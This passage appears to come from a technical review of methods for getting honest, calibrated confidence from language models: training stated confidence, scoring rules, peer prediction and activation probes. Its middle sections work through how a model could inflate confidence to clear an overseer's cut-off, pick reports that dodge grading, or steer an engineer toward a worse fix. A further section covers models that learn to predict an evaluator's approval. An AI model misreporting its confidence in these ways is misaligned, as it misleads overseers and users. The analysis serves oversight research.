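An earlier experiment used training examples that contained almost no low confidence. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) tried to teach the small model Gemma 3 4B to state in one run the confidence that would otherwise be estimated from ten samples. Cacioli sampled ten answers to each of 2,000 trivia questions and set the confidence target by how many were right, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. Cacioli's preregistered plan kept only questions whose most common answer was right, so that the model would not learn false answers.

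The attempt failed. The AUROC of stated confidence fell from 0.554 to 0.509, and accuracy fell from 57.2% to 49.6%. The filter had removed 893 questions, mostly ones where all ten samples were wrong. Nearly every remaining target was close to 95%, so the model could fit the data by always stating a high number.

Cacioli then dropped the filter, and the AUROC rose to 0.774. A control model trained on shuffled targets had an AUROC of 0.501, so the gain did not come from learning the format. Dropping the filter was not part of the registered plan, however, and the result needs replication. The model trained without the filter also almost always stated a confidence of either 5% or 95%, and it was right on 22% of the answers at 5% and 77% of those at 95%. Its accuracy was still 7.5 percentage points below the original model's.

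Cacioli calls the targets self-consistency, but they count right answers rather than agreement between samples, so the method cannot work on questions without known answers. If the model gives the same wrong answer ten times, its agreement is perfect but its target is 5%. This makes the successful version more useful to an overseer, because it teaches the model to doubt the repeated errors that agreement misses.

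### Unfamiliar tasks

A developer can train only on questions with known answers, but an overseer most needs help on other kinds of questions. In *RL-ARC* (October 2026), Lee and Lee tried to make the training transfer better to those questions by also asking the model how confident it is in its reasoning. Their method subtracts an extra penalty from the Brier-based reward, proportional to $(c_a-c_r)^2$ when the answer is right and to $c_r^2$ when it is wrong, where $c_a$ is the model's confidence in its answer and $c_r$ is its confidence in its reasoning.

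With both penalties in place, the reward is no longer proper for the answer confidence. If each has a weight of 1, the expected reward peaks at

$$c_a=\frac{p}{1+p(1-p)}$$

which is 0.4 when the true probability is 0.5. The method therefore rewards some understatement, by an amount that depends on the weights. This isn't the main reason for its lower calibration error, however. On unfamiliar tasks, the penalty for wrong answers alone reduced the ECE from 0.20 to 0.15, and used alone it leaves the best answer confidence at $p$. Perhaps the model's two numbers tend to move together, so that pushing one down lowers the other.

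The table shows results on unfamiliar tasks for models trained on mathematics. The three values in each cell are for the original model, the Brier-based reward, and that reward with CalibSFT or the RL-ARC penalties. The two studies used different test sets, so their rows aren't directly comparable.

| Model and addition | AUROC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, CalibSFT | 0.66 → 0.69 → 0.71 | 0.47 → 0.31 → 0.18 | 0.45 → 0.31 → 0.23 |
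| Qwen3-8B, RL-ARC | 0.65 → 0.66 → 0.69 | 0.34 → 0.22 → 0.17 | 0.34 → 0.26 → 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, RL-ARC | 0.53 → 0.54 → 0.54 | 0.49 → 0.20 → 0.16 | 0.49 → 0.28 → 0.26 |

The ECE fell by half or more in each case, but it was still between 0.16 and 0.18. Combining CalibSFT with the other four reinforcement learning methods gave similar values, from 0.17 to 0.19. The final Brier scores are close to 0.25, the score for always stating 50% confidence.

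Training on one kind of task can also damage the answers on another. One version of Damani and colleagues' mathematics model first learned from 500 examples of written uncertainty analysis. On unfamiliar tasks, it was better calibrated than their main mathematics model but less accurate (43.8% compared with 50.9%). It often found the right answer in its working and then put an unrelated number in the answer field. Warning against this in the prompt raised its accuracy to 49.8%.

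On unfamiliar tasks, this training improved ranking much less than calibration. It raised Qwen3-8B's AUROC by 0.04 to 0.06 over the original model. Qwen2.5-7B's AUROC stayed at 0.54, barely above chance.

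## When a scoring rule does not secure an honest report

A proper scoring rule makes the true probability the best number to report, but only under four conditions:

- Someone eventually observes whether the answer was right, and the score uses that observation.
- The reporter maximizes its expected score.
- Nothing else that the reporter gains or loses depends on the report.
- The report does not change the outcome.

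*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) quotes John McCarthy's early statement of the last condition. In 1956, he assumed that neither the forecaster nor the person paying for the forecast could influence the event.

Training on questions with known answers nearly meets these conditions. They often fail in deployment, because nobody grades most answers, high confidence can get an answer past review, and a review can change the answer.

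### A stake in the number

Suppose a reporter pays the Brier penalty but also gains a benefit $b$ for each unit of confidence it states, perhaps because human raters prefer answers that sound sure. If the answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the expected payoff from stating $c$ is

$$bc-(c-p)^2-p(1-p)$$

The derivative with respect to $c$ is $b-2(c-p)$, which is zero at $c=p+b/2$. With $b=0.1$, the reporter adds 5 percentage points to every estimate, capped at 100%. This hurts calibration but mostly preserves the ranking, and an overseer with graded answers can measure the excess and subtract it.

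A cut-off does more damage. Suppose the overseer accepts every answer with a stated confidence of at least $t$, and acceptance is worth $B$ to the reporter. When $p$ is below $t$, the reporter can state $p$ and give up $B$, or state exactly $t$ and pay an extra penalty of $(t-p)^2$. Exaggerating pays as long as that penalty is no more than $B$, which means

$$p\ge t-\sqrt{B}$$

With $t=0.9$ and $B=0.04$, the reporter states 0.9 for every answer whose true probability is between 0.7 and 0.9. The overseer can no longer tell a 70% answer from a 90% one, and no rescaling of the stated confidences can separate them. The overseer can see one symptom without grading any answers, which is a spike in stated confidences at 0.9 and none between 0.7 and 0.9.

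Moving the cut-off to 0.95 only moves the spike, because the model then reports 0.95 whenever its confidence is between 0.75 and 0.95. Increasing the penalty does help. If it is four times as large, with the original cut-off, the model gains from exaggerating only when its confidence is at least 0.8. However, a developer would have to scale up the whole reward, because raising the weight on the Brier term alone can make deliberately wrong answers earn more reward.

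With people, larger payments can cause a different bias. Armantier and Treich (2013), in *Eliciting beliefs*, used theory and experiments to show how proper scoring rules distort the reports of risk-averse people when payments increase, when people have a financial stake in the event, and when they can hedge. Risk-averse people don't maximize the expected score. Under the Brier score, a report of 50% receives a penalty of 0.25 whatever happens, so they may shift their reports towards it. This bias is less of a concern for models because reinforcement learning normally maximizes the average reward. But the normalization step in GRPO, which made models overconfident, shows that a training method can also maximize something other than the expected score.

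### Outcomes seen only for some answers

An overseer usually learns whether an answer was right only if someone checks it or acts on it. If the stated confidence determines which answers are checked or acted on, a reporter can use it to avoid being graded. Suppose a Brier penalty applies only to graded answers. If the overseer checks only answers below 90%, the reporter can state 95% every time without penalty. If outcomes become known only for accepted answers, the reporter can avoid all penalties by stating confidence too low for acceptance.

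Economists study this problem in decision markets, where experts forecast what would happen under each available option and a decision maker then chooses an action. Robin Hanson introduced the term "decision market", according to *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011).

Suppose an engineer asks a model how likely each of two fixes is to cure a fault, then applies the one with the higher forecast. The model's own estimates are 60% for fix A and 20% for fix B. If it reports them, the engineer applies A, and the expected Brier penalty is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. If it instead reports 10% for A and 20% for B, the engineer applies B, and the expected penalty falls to 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. The false forecast for A is never tested because the engineer doesn't apply A. Misreporting therefore improves the model's expected score while reducing the chance of curing the fault from 60% to 20%.

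Othman and Sandholm showed in 2010 that a proper scoring rule can reward misreporting in this setting, as *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) recounts. Switching to another scoring rule is not a general solution because, according to *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021), any rule can fail to reward truthful reports when the decision maker always chooses the action with the best forecast.

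Chen and colleagues proposed choosing at random instead, with some chance of selecting every action. If the decision maker selects action $j$ with probability $\phi_j$ and divides the score $S_j$ by that probability, the action's expected contribution is

$$\phi_j\times\frac{S_j}{\phi_j}=S_j$$

Dividing each penalty by the probability of the choice cancels that probability in the expected penalty, so every forecast counts in full. If the engineer applies the favored fix 95% of the time and the other 5% of the time, any penalty on the unlikely choice is multiplied by 20. Stating 10% for A now adds (0.6 − 0.1)² = 0.25 to the expected penalty, and the model gains nothing by steering the choice.

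*Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) describes two drawbacks of stochastic decision rules. The decision maker must sometimes take an action that looks worse, and very small selection probabilities make the rewards highly variable. An overseer can avoid the first drawback by randomizing which answers to grade instead of which to act on. For example, they could grade every answer with a reported confidence below 90% and a random 5% of the rest, giving each answer in the random sample 20 times the weight. This takes checking time but doesn't require accepting any bad answers.

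Another remedy is to reward the reporter for the result as well as for accuracy. Boeken and colleagues prove that in some decision settings, adding a suitably scaled proper score to the decision maker's own utility makes correct reporting optimal. Correctness minus the Brier score has this form. In the engineer's case, an honest forecast that leads to A receives 0.6² = 0.36 on average, while steering the engineer to B receives at most 0.2² = 0.04. However, this reward secures an honest number only for the fix the engineer applies, because the model could state anything below 60% for B and receive the same reward.

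### Reports that change the outcome

A model's stated confidence in a sum doesn't change whether the sum is right, but it can change the outcome that a system records. Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of being right, and the system sends every answer with a stated confidence below 90% to a reviewer, whose corrections raise that chance to 98%. If the system scores the final version, no report is accurate. Any report below 90% is too low, because the reviewed answer is right 98% of the time, and any report of 90% or more is too high, because the answer skips review and is right only 60% of the time.

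Boeken and colleagues discuss the same difficulty in epidemic forecasts. A forecast of rising infections may lead a government to impose measures that prevent the rise. They propose forecasting the outcome given a particular response, such as how many infections will follow if the government does nothing. An overseer would similarly ask for the probability that the original answer is right, and score that answer instead of the corrected one.

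Oesterheld and colleagues analyze the general case, in which the probability of the event is a function $f(p)$ of the reported probability $p$. A report is honest when $f(p)=p$, meaning that it matches the event's probability after the report has had its effect. They prove that for every strictly proper scoring rule, there is some $f$ with exactly one honest report for which a different report scores better. For an $f$ drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, the best-scoring report is almost never honest unless it is 0 or 1.

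In one of their examples, a newspaper's AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers use the prediction to decide whether to withdraw their money. After a report of $p$, the probability of a run is

$$f(p)=p-1.5\,(p-0.1)(p-0.6)(p-0.9)$$

The honest reports are therefore 10%, 60% and 90%. Applying the Brier penalty gives:

| Reported chance of a run | Actual chance after the report | Expected penalty |
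|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8.2% | 0.078 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

The AI scores best by reporting a 100% chance of a bank run. That report is inaccurate, but it makes a run very likely, and the Brier penalty is lower when the outcome is easier to predict.

Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated predictions over five outcomes with randomly chosen linear influence. The average distance between the best-scoring report and the resulting probabilities was 0.10. For events with two outcomes, such as right or wrong, they prove that a suitable scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small if the report's influence is bounded. But any such rule must punish errors far more heavily in some parts of the probability scale than in others. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

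A different training procedure avoids the problem by treating the outcomes as fixed while it adjusts the reports, then collecting new outcomes and repeating. Under suitable conditions this converges to an honest report, because training never rewards a report for influencing the event.

### Questions nobody can grade

If nobody will ever learn the right answer, a scoring rule has no outcome to use. Peer prediction replaces the outcome with other respondents' reports. Its best-known form is the Bayesian truth serum, which Dražen Prelec proposed in 2004. Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, describe how it works. Each respondent gives an answer and also predicts what share of the group will give each answer. A respondent who answers $k$ and predicts shares $y_j$ scores

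$$\ln\frac{\bar{x}_k}{\bar{y}_k}+\sum_j \bar{x}_j\ln\frac{y_j}{\bar{x}_j}$$

where $\bar{x}_j$ is the actual share who gave answer $j$ and $\bar{y}_j$ is the geometric mean of the predictions for it. The left-hand term rewards answers that are more common than the group predicted, and the sum penalizes inaccurate predictions.

Suppose ten people answer whether Sydney is the capital of Australia. Six say yes, and each predicts that 80% of the group will say yes. The other four know that the capital is Canberra and say no, but they expect the mistake to be common and predict that 70% will say yes.

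| Answer | Actual share | Predicted share (geometric mean) | Score for the answer | Score for the prediction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 60% | 75.8% | −0.23 | −0.10 | −0.34 |
| No | 40% | 23.5% | +0.53 | −0.02 | +0.51 |

"No" scores higher although it is the minority answer, because it is more common than the group expected. The scheme relies on people treating their own opinion as evidence about what others think. Someone who believes the answer is no will expect "no" to be more common than other people predict, so they expect to score better by saying so. Prelec proved that in a large group whose members share the same prior beliefs, each member expects the best score from reporting honestly if everyone else does too.

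The truth serum rewards people for reporting what they believe, even though they can all be wrong. If all ten believed that Sydney was the capital and predicted that everyone would answer yes, they would all score zero and nothing in the scores would reveal the error. Mytsyk and colleagues also point out that on a yes-or-no question, a group whose members all report the opposite of what they believe scores as well as an honest group.

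They used the score to train the small model SmolLM3-3B not to adopt a user's mistaken opinion, with 64 of its responses to each question as the group. When the user voiced an opinion on 100 true-or-false test questions, the share of answers that changed fell from 23% to 4%, and accuracy rose from 80% to 93%. The same test showed no clear improvement for three of the four other models they trained. Training only on the prediction part of the score, which ignores the model's own answer, reduced the changes nearly as much. Their theory doesn't explain this, so the improvement is weak evidence that the truth serum works for the reasons Prelec gave.

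In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) score answers by how much they help a separate model predict other models' answers. If seeing an answer raises the probability that the predicting model gives to another model's answer from 20% to 40%, the answer it saw scores $\ln(0.4/0.2)=0.69$. In one experiment, they fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on false answers and then trained it to prefer answers with high scores. The second step restored most of the lost accuracy, even though the predicting model had only 135 million parameters. Their main theorem assumes that all the models have the same prior beliefs. A second theorem relaxes this assumption for large and diverse groups, but neither covers models that coordinate their answers.

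Both methods are weaker when models make the same mistakes, because a shared misconception helps predict other models' answers just as shared knowledge does. In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) tested a related rule that chooses whichever answer is more common than predicted. They used five open-weight models and 25 samples per model on each question. Neither this rule nor any of the four other ways they tried of combining answers consistently beat a single sample.

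On the yes-or-no questions from Humanity's Last Exam, the answer that was less common than predicted was right 80% of the time, so the rule usually chose the wrong one. This may be partly because the benchmark's makers kept questions that leading models had got wrong. On the other benchmarks, reversing the rule gave results near chance, so an overseer can't fix the rule by always reversing it.

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues also showed the models strings of 32 random characters and told them to pick A, B, C or D. Although there was no correct answer, agreement between some pairs of models was well above chance, with a Cohen's kappa of up to 0.35 (0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement). A peer-prediction score could reward this agreement even though it contains no information about any answer.

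Peer prediction also doesn't directly produce the probability that an answer is right, which is what an overseer wants. The truth serum instead elicits an answer and a forecast of other answers.

### Calibration and sincerity

The theory of scoring rules describes a reporter that works out which report will score best, but a trained network needn't do this. After training, its reports are usually not scored, and it applies whatever rule it has learned. It may have learned to report its own estimate, or to follow some other rule that gave similar numbers on the training questions. The two rules can give different numbers on unfamiliar questions, so training with a proper scoring rule doesn't guarantee honest reports later.

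Grading a model's answers tests whether its stated confidence is calibrated, but doesn't show whether it is sincere, meaning that it matches the model's own estimate, accurate or not. Suppose a model's internal estimates separate questions it has a 90% chance of getting right from an equal number it has a 50% chance of getting right. If it states 70% for all of them, it is calibrated, because it is right 70% of the time overall, but it is not sincere. A model that reports its own estimate of 90% but is right only 60% of the time is sincere but not calibrated.

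Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, make a similar distinction for answers. They call an answer truthful if it is true, and honest if it is the one the model considers most probable. In one of their examples, developers train a model to say whether code is correct, using a human engineer's judgments as labels. The engineer labels every training example correctly but would miss subtle faults in harder code. A model that learned to predict correctness and a model that learned to predict the engineer's judgments would behave identically in training, but only the first would report the faults in the harder code.

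One theorem shows that if training does not favor any of several equally capable models, it may produce the one that predicts the evaluator, even if all the training feedback was correct. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that a model can learn to predict, every fully capable model will predict the evaluator. For perfect feedback, the theorem shows only that training can produce such a model, not how often it does. Real training methods may favor one kind of model over the other, and the theorem doesn't establish which.

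The same ambiguity applies to stated confidence. A model might estimate a 60% chance that a program is right and a 95% chance that a reviewer will approve it. If reviewers were always right in training, a proper scoring rule would have rewarded the model equally for reporting the chance of correctness or the chance of approval. An overseer who later reads "95%" on a program too difficult to review can't tell which of the two it refers to.

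A model may also have no stable estimate to report. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) tested this with 16 prompts about each of 500 cases in each of three areas: screening for kidney disease, the hidden-role game Werewolf, and forecasts of social science experiments. Some prompts asked for a probability and others for a decision, such as whether to take a bet at given odds. Smolin and Wilder then checked whether a single number per case, which they interpret as the model's degree of belief, could predict the responses.

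For highly capable models, a numerical belief inferred from one group of responses predicted the others fairly well, ranking them correctly in roughly 80% to 95% of comparisons. Stated probabilities were fairly good measures of this inferred belief. Less capable models were much less consistent, and their responses depended more on how the prompt framed the decision. The belief also changed as a model reasoned, so a stated confidence may describe one run and not what the model would conclude in general.

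The number a capable model states is consistent with the decisions it makes, which is some evidence of sincerity. It isn't evidence that the number is accurate, since stated confidence predicted decisions better than it predicted correctness in Kumaran's experiments. An overseer can check consistency without graded answers by asking for a probability and then offering bets at several odds. A model that states 90% but refuses a bet worth taking at 70% has given at least one unreliable response. But a model that is confidently wrong can pass this test by using the same mistaken estimate every time.

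## Probes of a model's internal activations

A probe predicts whether a model's answer is right from the activations the model computes while producing it. Unlike a scoring rule, which has to reward the model for reporting its own estimate, a probe doesn't use a report, so the incentives that distort stated confidence don't directly affect it.

### Building and testing a probe

Researchers first collect a model's answers to many questions and grade them, with $y_i=1$ for a right answer and $y_i=0$ for a wrong one. They then record the activations at a chosen layer and token, often the last token of the answer. This gives a list of several thousand numbers, $h_i$, for each answer. The simplest probe is a logistic classifier, which multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability:

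$$p_i=\sigma(w\cdot h_i+b),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

A total of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and a total of 1.4 gives 0.80. Training chooses the weights $w$ and the offset $b$ that minimize

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl[y_i\log p_i+(1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\bigr]$$

The probe's training loss, cross-entropy, is the logarithmic scoring rule with its sign reversed. The rule's conditions hold because every training answer has a grade and misreporting a probability doesn't reduce the expected loss. Probes are therefore often well calibrated on questions similar to the training questions.

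A probe trained to predict whether a model's answer is wrong must be tested on questions that do not appear in its training data. If answers to the same question appear in both the training and test data, the probe can score well by memorizing which questions the model tends to get wrong. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, reports that this kind of mistake inflated the results of an earlier paper on the same model.

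A high score on new questions shows that the activations contain information about correctness that a simple formula can extract. Only an intervention on the activations can show whether the model uses this information. *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (2026) describes a probe that estimates how difficult a problem is for a reasoning model. Shifting the activations along the probe's direction changed the probe's estimates in later layers but not how long the model reasoned. Kumaran and colleagues, however, changed a model's stated confidence by shifting its activations, so some extractable information does affect behavior.

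### Checking the intermediate answers of a reasoning model

In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (April 2025), Zhang, Chen and colleagues tested probes on six reasoning models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. A reasoning trace often contains several candidate answers, so they split each trace at words such as "wait" and "alternatively", which tend to mark a new attempt. Gemini 2.0 Flash extracted the candidate answer from each piece and graded it against the known solution. The probe took as input the last layer's activations at the end of each piece. It could have a small hidden layer, but in many cases the settings search selected a plain logistic classifier.

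On new problems from the same dataset, AUROC was generally above 0.7, and it exceeded 0.9 for a 32-billion-parameter model on AIME. ECE was at most 0.10 in 21 of the 24 model-dataset pairs.

These figures are good, but less impressive than they may look. The probe for R1-Distill-Llama-8B had a Brier score of 0.14 on MATH, a set of competition problems. About 77% of the model's candidate answers were right, so giving every answer a 77% chance of being right would have scored about 0.18. On the logic puzzles of KnowLogic, the same model's probe had an AUROC of only 0.67.

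Zhang and colleagues also trained a probe to predict whether the next candidate answer would be right before the model had finished writing it. For R1-Distill-Llama-8B on MATH, the probe's accuracy was about 65% a tenth of the way through a piece of reasoning, 69% halfway and 79% at the end. AUROC also rose along the piece, which is better evidence than accuracy because always predicting "right" would be correct about 79% of the time. The probe's prediction isn't a pure forecast, though, because every piece after the first follows an earlier candidate answer, and the model may only be re-checking that answer.

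The probe was accurate enough for the researchers to use it to decide when the model should stop reasoning. They accepted the first candidate answer whose score passed a threshold and discarded the rest of the trace.

| Rule | Accuracy on MATH | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|
| Full trace | 88.6% | none |
| Stop when the probe reaches 0.90 | 88.6% | 19% |
| Stop when the probe reaches 0.85 | 88.2% | 24% |

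At a threshold of 0.80, accuracy was 87.4%, compared with about 82.5% for a rule that stopped after a fixed number of candidate answers and used a similar number of tokens. The probe therefore distinguished between traces, as well as removing text that was unnecessary in all of them.

### Harder tests

An overseer who can read a model's activations can usually also read its reasoning trace, so a probe is only worth using if it outperforms a classifier that reads the text. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, using hard mathematics problems and Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Their probe had an AUROC of 0.81 for both models, while a classifier that used eleven features of the text, such as how often the model backtracked, reached 0.78 and 0.77. The probe's advantage was real,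 but it was below 0.05, the minimum the researchers had decided in advance to count as evidence that the probe used information in the activations.

They also looked at which errors the probe missed. To classify a wrong trace, they restarted the model from many points along it, usually 8 or 16 times per point, and counted how often it reached the right answer. This gave three types of error:

- In a *capability gap*, almost no continuation succeeds, even from the bare question.
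- In a *derailed trace*, success is possible at first but becomes almost impossible after a particular step.
- In a *near miss*, success remains possible at every point the researchers checked.

For the 8-billion-parameter model, the probe gave a score of at least 0.5 to 81% of derailed traces and a similar share of capability gaps, but to only 47% of near misses. Flagging traces below a higher cut-off would catch more errors of every type, but it wouldn't change how the scores rank them. A random derailed trace scored higher than a random near miss 76% of the time. So the probe was worst at finding the errors that the model could no longer correct by reasoning further. A second probe, trained on the success rates of restarted traces, reversed this ranking. It also differed from the first in several other ways, so the training labels may not be the reason.

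No single probe was better at finding the step where a trace went wrong than a rule that always guessed a point late in the trace. A probe may still help an overseer decide which answer to check.

In *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early-Detection*, Oladri, Mohamed and Jawahar (2026) tried to predict failure much earlier. They gave a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model 200 AIME problems, with a limit of 10,000 tokens per problem. The model was still reasoning at the limit in 43.5% of runs. Only 11.5% of those runs produced a right answer, compared with 96.5% of the runs that finished. A probe that read the activations after 50 tokens had an AUROC of 0.615 for predicting which runs would finish, compared with 0.541 for a baseline of entropy and repetition measures.

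This is weak evidence. The probe's average advantage across nine positions in the trace was 0.035 (p = 0.063). Oladri and colleagues also replaced any AUROC below 0.5 with one minus that value, which makes a useless probe look slightly better than chance.

They argue that difficulty doesn't explain the failures, because a problem's position in the competition, where later problems are harder, accounts for less than 19% of the variation in whether a run finishes. But that corresponds to a correlation of 0.43, or an AUROC of roughly 0.75, so the problem's number alone would probably have predicted failure better than the probe did.

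*ChainUQ* extends probing by adding a check of the reasoning. A small network computes an initial score from the activations of a trace, with emphasis on its conclusion. A calibrator then adjusts this score using several kinds of evidence, including another model's judgments of whether each step follows. With Llama 3.1 8B, an ordinary model prompted to reason, the initial score had an AUROC of 0.759 on HotpotQA, only slightly above the 0.749 of the best existing classifier in the comparison.

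The calibrator helped much more, lowering the Brier score from 0.157 to 0.049 compared with a standard rescaling of the first score. Much of this gain may come from the judge rather than the activations. The judge is a 24-billion-parameter model that reads the trace alongside the source text.

### Errors or difficult questions?

The main objection to probes is that they may detect difficult questions rather than wrong answers. *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* found that probes could read difficulty from the activations at every layer of four reasoning models, and that surface features of the problem explained about half of the variation in the probe's output.

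A probe of this kind can have a respectable AUROC. Suppose a model answers 100 easy questions, of which it gets 90 right, and 100 hard ones, of which it gets 50 right. A probe gives every easy question a high score and every hard question a low one. Of the 140 right answers, 64% are to easy questions, compared with 17% of the 60 wrong ones. The AUROC is

$$0.643\times0.833+\tfrac12\,(0.643\times0.167+0.357\times0.833)=0.74$$

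This is in the range that many studies report, but the probe detects nothing about any particular answer. It would still help an overseer, because most of the errors would be among the hard questions. But it would miss every error on an easy question and be useless on a set where all the questions are hard. The overseer might also get the same information more easily from the question itself.

A within-question test removes difficulty from the comparison. Researchers sample several answers to each question and keep the questions that received both right and wrong ones. They pair each right answer $i$ with each wrong answer $j$ to the same question, and count how often the probe's score $s$ is higher for the right one. If $M$ is the set of pairs, the result is

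$$W=\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{(i,j)\in M}\mathbf{1}[s_i>s_j]$$

Both answers in a pair are to the same question, so the difficulty is the same. A probe that detects only difficulty gives them equal scores, and $W$ is 0.5 when ties count as half. In the example above, the probe's AUROC would fall from 0.74 to chance.

Kirin ran this test in a 2026 study of Ouro-RLTT, a looped language model with 2.6 billion parameters. A looped model runs the same layers several times for each token, and this one runs its 48 layers four times. The questions were synthetic logic problems, each with a few facts and rules and a statement to mark as true, false or unknown. The probe read only the first 48 tokens of reasoning, and only from responses that had not yet stated an answer.

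On the first set of questions, the probe predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.758, while the probabilities of the same tokens gave 0.515. Kirin then generated 1,164 new questions and added six facts about each one to the baseline, such as the length of the prompt and the number of rules. The results were:

| Signal, second set of questions | AUROC across questions |
|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.530 |
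| Token probabilities and facts about the question | 0.681 |
| Activations | 0.683 |
| All of these | 0.734 |

Once the baseline included the facts about the question, the activations added only 0.053, and the confidence interval just included zero. (One of the six facts was which option is correct, which an overseer wouldn't know. Kirin included it because the activations already contained it.)

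The result was clearer in the within-question test. Across 73 pairs of new answers, the probe scored the right one higher 74% of the time (confidence interval 64% to 83%), compared with 52% for the baseline. The probe's scores therefore reflected something about the particular attempt as well as the difficulty of the question.

The probe may simply have detected that the model was moving quickly towards an answer. The wrong answer arrived sooner than the right one in 78% of pairs, and the probe was correct in 76% of these but only 52% of the others. The signal was also visible in the text, since a classifier that counted words in the same 48 tokens did as well as the probe, at 75%. The result may not generalize, because the same test was inconclusive on grade-school mathematics (53%) and on a sister model (57%).

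The within-question test matters for any system that chooses between attempts at the same question. Bahuguna found that token probabilities barely differ between right and wrong answers to the same question, which is why they don't help to weight votes. A probe that passes the test could do better. Kirin used a probe to choose among four finished answers to each of 32 questions. The probe picked a right answer for 27 questions, compared with about 21 expected by chance. A selector that used only surface features such as length picked a right answer for 24, and the difference is too small to tell whether the probe is better.

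The early probe also didn't measurably improve the choice of which answers to withhold once the baseline included agreement between finished samples, length, token probability and facts about the question. But when all the samples agreed, the probe still separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.69. That result rests on only 36 wrong answers, but they are repeated errors, which agreement can't detect.

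### New kinds of question

An overseer will often want to use a probe on questions unlike those it was trained on. Zhang and colleagues measured how well this works for R1-Distill-Llama-8B. Each cell gives the AUROC, then the ECE.

| Training data | GSM8K | MATH | AIME | KnowLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.82 / 0.05 | 0.80 / 0.08 | 0.69 / 0.25 | 0.56 / 0.10 |
| MATH | 0.83 / 0.04 | 0.84 / 0.03 | 0.76 / 0.28 | 0.63 / 0.08 |
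| KnowLogic | 0.77 / 0.17 | 0.74 / 0.19 | 0.81 / 0.31 | 0.67 / 0.07 |

The probes transferred well between the two easier mathematics sets. On AIME, they ranked answers only somewhat worse, but their calibration was far worse. This is probably because a probe's scores reflect how often the model was right in the probe's training data. About 77% of the model's candidate answers were right on MATH and only 35% on AIME, so a probe trained on MATH greatly overestimates the chance that an AIME answer is right. A small sample of graded answers would be enough to correct the scale of the scores. The AIME results are also uncertain because they cover only 30 problems.

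Probes trained on one task usually perform better than chance on others, but transfer is often weak. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained a probe on each of 25 reasoning tasks to tell successful reasoning states from failed ones, then tested it on the other 24. For both models in the study, the AUROC was above 0.5 in 587 of the 600 pairs of tasks. For Llama 3.1 8B, the average was 0.71 between tasks of the same type and 0.65 between tasks of different types. Transfer to and from arithmetic was the weakest, at 0.55 to 0.63.

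Probes that predict something other than whether an answer is right can transfer to harder questions with little loss. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) trained probes on MMLU to predict one of four options, then applied them to the harder GPQA Diamond. Further training on 19 GPQA questions raised accuracy by at most about 0.2 percentage points, although so few questions could hardly have taught the probes much.

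### When nobody can grade the answers

Training a probe requires graded answers, which an overseer may not have for the hardest tasks. The overseer can train it on easier questions, but as the AIME results show, the scores may then be badly calibrated, and without grades the overseer can't measure by how much. A probe trained on a human reviewer's judgments has the ambiguity that Friedl and colleagues describe, because it may learn to predict the reviewer's approval instead of correctness.

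Some methods don't use grades. In *U-Space*, Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026) start with lists of words that express doubt or certainty. For each word, they calculate the direction in the activations that makes the model more likely to write it later. Subtracting the certainty directions from the doubt directions gives four axes, for ambiguity, missing information, conflicting evidence and general uncertainty. They measure how closely the activations at the end of the reasoning trace align with these axes and multiply the result by the average token entropy of the trace.

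They tested three reasoning models with roughly 24 to 31 billion parameters on four benchmarks. In a second evaluation, they compared only answers of similar length:

| Signal | AUROC | AUROC at similar length |
|---|---|---|
| U-Space score | 0.711 | 0.693 |
| Token entropy alone | 0.673 | 0.658 |
| Supervised probe | 0.688 | 0.633 |
| Trace length | 0.686 | 0.524 |

The score beat the supervised probe without using any grades. But that probe learned from contrasts between honest and dishonest responses, so the comparison doesn't show how the method would do against a probe like Zhang and colleagues'. Controlling for length doesn't remove the effect of difficulty, and Braun and colleagues did not run a within-question test.

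Their steering experiments are stronger evidence that the model uses these directions. Adding one of them to the activations could make the model hesitate even on simple questions. But the method can only detect doubt that the model represents internally, so a mistake made without such doubt would look like a correct answer.

*Measuring Mechanistic Uncertainty in Large Language Models via Causal Robustness* (Komanduri, Afshar and colleagues, 2026) measures how far a model's activations must be shifted before its answer changes. Wrong answers changed more easily than right ones on average, with an AUROC between 0.56 and 0.75 across five question-answering datasets and three ordinary models. The AUROC was below 0.6 for all three models on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, where wrong answers can be hard to change. The method also takes a lot of compute, because it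 tries up to 50 shift sizes in each of two directions and generates a new answer each time.

### Access to the model and later versions of it

A customer who buys answers through a commercial interface can't read the model's activations, so they can't build a probe. The provider could run one and return its score with each answer. This would take very little computation, since a logistic probe needs only one weighted sum per answer. The customer would then have to trust the provider's tests or check the scores against graded answers.

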